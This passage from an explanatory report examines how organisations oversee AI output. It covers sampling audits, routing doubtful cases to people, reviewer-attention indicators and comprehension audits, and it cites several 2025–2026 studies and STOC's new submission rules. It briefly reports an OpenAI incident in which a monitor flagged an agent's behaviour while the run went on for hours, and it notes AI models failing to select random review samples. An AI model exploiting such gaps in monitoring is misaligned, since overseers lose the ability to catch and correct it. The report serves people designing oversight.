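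| Serious or lasting loss, no adequate machine check, reviewers did badly in step one | No use of AI | Predicting who will quit, to decide on promotions |

The law may rule out some of these choices whatever the answers are. For the last row, doing without AI isn't automatically safer. If managers' guesses about who will quit are worse than the model's, the company should stop basing promotions on such predictions rather than go back to the guesses.

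Ghanem's framework for security work uses similar criteria and adds two. The first is whether the decision has to be made faster than a competent person could review it. This is often true of blocking a suspicious network address, so Ghanem would let the AI act alone within limits that an accountable person has set beforehand, with blocks that expire automatically. The second is whether an adversary can influence the AI's input. For example, a photograph sorter is a safe candidate for unsupervised use only until sellers learn which pictures get their products into a better category.

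The framework is a proposal with no experiment behind it, and each organisation has to decide what counts as a high or low loss. Its most useful advice is to classify actions rather than whole jobs. For example, a testing agent may attack an isolated copy of a system by itself but need a person's approval before it touches the live one. Jarmak similarly recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, without treating success in one class, such as sorting photographs, as evidence about another, such as issuing refunds.

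### When does a specification repay its cost?

If a specification takes 40 hours to write and replaces a 15-minute review of each item, it breaks even after 40 ÷ 0.25, or 160 items. A company that pays 50 people weekly would reach that number in its fourth week. Someone who writes one report a quarter would need 40 years.

This assumes the two methods let equally many errors through. Suppose the specification lets through one more faulty item per 100 items than the reviewer did, and each faulty item wastes ten hours. That adds 0.1 hours per item, so the specification saves only 0.15 hours per item and breaks even at 267 items. If it lets through 2.5 more faulty items per 100, the extra losses cancel the saving and it never breaks even. A specification that catches more errors than the reviewer did breaks even sooner.

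The calculation should also include upkeep. If the rules change every year and updating the specification takes ten hours, the time saved on the first 40 items each year only offsets the update. The experts who write specifications may also earn more than the people who would otherwise do the reviews. If they earn twice as much, the original break-even point doubles to 320 items.

### Step three: audit a random sample of unreviewed work

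An organisation that leaves work unreviewed should still have someone carefully check a random sample of it. If the AI's error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random items contain no error is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if a check of *n* items finds no errors, the organisation can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. For 300 items, that limit is 1%.

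This assumes that the auditor never misses an error. An auditor who catches only a share *q* of them finds errors at a rate of *q*·*p*, so the bound becomes 3/(*qn*). With the 60% hit rate from step one, 300 clean items show that the error rate is below about 1.7%, and a bound of 1% requires 500 clean items. If the real errors are harder to catch than the planted ones, *q* is lower than 60% and the error rate could be above these bounds.

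An organisation that finds an error in its sample can keep its count and use a higher upper limit for the error rate. With a perfect auditor, the limit is about 4.7/*n* for one error among *n* items and about 6.3/*n* for two. One error in 300 items is therefore compatible with a rate of up to 1.6%. An organisation that keeps drawing new samples until one has no errors is misleading itself. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) similarly states that its guarantees hold only if people settle on the procedure before they see any results.

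Sampling is a poor way to rule out rare disasters. To show that an AI makes a ruinous error less than once in 10,000 items, even an auditor who never misses an error would have to read about 30,000 items without finding a ruinous one. This is why step two covers the worst loss as well as the average one.

The auditor can learn more from the same effort by grouping the items according to how confident the AI was. Suppose it was confident about 9,000 items and unsure about 1,000. The auditor checks a random 200 from each group and finds two errors in the first and 30 in the second. The estimated error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 15%, or 2.4%. Pooling the two samples without weighting them would wrongly give 8%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that such estimates stay valid even if the AI's confidence is badly calibrated, because they rely on random sampling within each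 group.

The AI shouldn't choose the random sample for human review. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) asked four models to send a random 1% of customer requests to human review. One chose predictably from the request numbers, and the others chose hardly any. All four closely followed random numbers supplied from outside, so an ordinary program can make the draw.

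Auditors should also record the AI's errors before anyone corrects them. If an agent is right two thirds of the time and reviewers fix 70% of its errors, 90% of the delivered work is correct. A manager who sees only the 90% may decide that the agent no longer needs reviewers, but without them the figure will drop to 67%. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this danger "masking". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies keep this kind of record for random samples of their agents' output, noting what review each item had, how severe any defects were and how long it took to find them.

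The company should repeat the audit, and measure the hit rate *q* again, whenever it changes the model.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

Between reading everything and reading a sample, an organisation can send only the doubtful cases to people, as in the earlier fact-checking experiment. Two other studies tested this along with several kinds of AI help for reviewers, and the results depended heavily on the task.

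Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI system judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The AI judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of its usable answers that matched its majority answer. People decided the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or less. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time.

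| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people | 89.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its evidence | 91.3% |

The gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the gains. They also needed several people per sentence, which costs more than using a single reviewer.

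A list of search results and quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, helped people most. It raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, and did not measurably reduce it on the others. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better where the AI was right but significantly worse where it was wrong, so they gained little overall.

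In a later round, the raters' unaided accuracy over all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the evidence no longer helped them. The fullest display, with the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate than they were with no help. If an organisation tests an assistant on beginners and keeps using it as they gain skill, the assistant may end up making them less accurate.

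Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested routing on a wider mix of work, including difficult science questions, long documents and conversations in which someone might be lying. Routing raised accuracy only from 68.9%, for the AI alone, to 69.3%.

There were two reasons. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items, so even perfect routing could not have added more than 8.9 percentage points to the AI's accuracy. The AI was also about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence could not be used to identify those items.

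Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with an explanation, on the items where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%, a lead of less than one item in a test of 122. Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions, and they did not get significantly better at catching the AI's errors. Splitting questions into smaller parts helped with long documents and factual searches but made no difference in detecting deception.

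Neither study used experts in the subject, and the AI in the newer one, GPT-5-mini, was a small model that is now well behind the best. The exact gains won't carry over to another workplace, but a company can run the same calculation on its own work. It can have the AI and its reviewers separately judge a few hundred items with known answers, then count the items that only the reviewers got right. If those make up 1% of the total, routing items between the AI and the reviewers can add at most one percentage point to the AI's accuracy.

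It should also measure how well the AI's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one system needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. Choosing between them on accuracy alone could have given reviewers a third more cases.

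### Putting oversight where it improves most

The remaining middle courses are proposals, although the last of them is now under way as an experiment.

Azevedo's formula for dividing supervision among tasks gives the most to those where the AI is right about 75% of the time. Where the AI is usually wrong, most of the output needs redoing anyway, and where it is nearly always right, reviewers seldom find anything. A task where it is right 99% of the time would get about 30% as much supervision as one where it is right 75% of the time. Azevedo tested the theory only in simulations and on a partly real, reconstructed workflow. The formula also has no term for how much damage an error does, so applied literally, it would take supervision away from an AI that is right about drug doses 99% of the time.

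The same paper has a simpler and more useful calculation, which a manager can do before promising a level of quality. If an agent is right 55% of the time and reviewers find and repair 65% of its errors, reviewing everything adds 0.45 × 65%, or about 29 percentage points, for a total of 84%. The reviewers therefore cannot reach a target of 90%. To reach 80%, they have to add 25 points, which means reviewing about 85% of the items.

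### Signs that reviewers are really reviewing

Ghanem lists indicators of whether a review is more than a formality. They include the share of planted faults that reviewers catch over time, the time they spend compared with the time available for the decision, and how often they record their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Another is how often they overrule the AI compared with how often it is wrong. If an AI gets 5% of its items wrong, 200 items should contain about ten faults, so a reviewer who has accepted all 200 is almost certainly not catching them. But someone who rejects a random 5% would look perfect on this measure, so it should be used together with the results on planted faults.

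Pistillo and colleagues would also measure the time between an agent's action and a person correcting it. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, which a hit rate would count as a success. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

Ghanem also predicts that, when volumes are high, carefully auditing a sample will catch more faults than asking people to approve every item. Nobody has tested this directly, and too small a sample could catch fewer. For example, if tired reviewers catch 10% of faults when they approve everything, and fresh ones catch 80% of the faults in a sample, the sample has to cover more than an eighth of the work to catch more. A smaller sample can do better only if faults repeat, so that finding one leads to a correction that prevents the others. An audit also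 usually comes after the work has taken effect, so the prediction is most plausible for reversible actions.

### Asking people to explain the work

A different approach is to test whether anyone understands the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes this for companies that use AI to develop AI. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and, at short notice, question the people responsible for it, much as in a thesis defence. Those people could use AI to find and display the work but not to answer questions. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they could show they understood it.

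If the people responsible would fail on a quarter of the company's projects, auditing 17 projects at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits.

Nobody has piloted these audits, but Bodkin and colleagues offer some evidence of the problem from public AI projects on GitHub. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%, while reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by roughly half. Among changes with no detected AI use, the share that received a formal review stayed at about 80%, so a company that tracked only whether reviews took place would have missed the fall in comments. The comment rate is a weak measure of attention, though, because it might also fall if code became cleaner or discussions moved elsewhere.

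Someone can understand a piece of work and still miss its faults, but a good question can reveal some of them. An auditor who asked the product manager which column in the data recorded the departures would have quickly exposed the fault in the quitting model. But the auditor has to know enough to ask that question. Good auditors will be scarce for the same reason as good reviewers, though each one needs to examine only a few projects.

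STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is already trying a lighter version. According to its *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, each author may therefore submit at most five papers, submissions will be public and carry the authors' names, and every paper needs a video in which an author explains it. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose how. The programme committee describes the rules as experiments.

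STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require the video to last 20 to 30 minutes and show a human author presenting, although AI may help with the slides. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The public list shows 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years. Their videos would total nearly 700 hours, or seven hours per committee member.

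STOC will notify authors in February 2027, so there are no results yet. The number of submissions is slightly above the 1,200 to 1,600 that the committee had thought reasonable to expect, but it might have been even higher without the rules. A video is easier to pass than an oral examination, because an author can rehearse it and nobody can interrupt with a question. It can show that somebody understands the argument, but reviewers still have to check whether the proof is correct.
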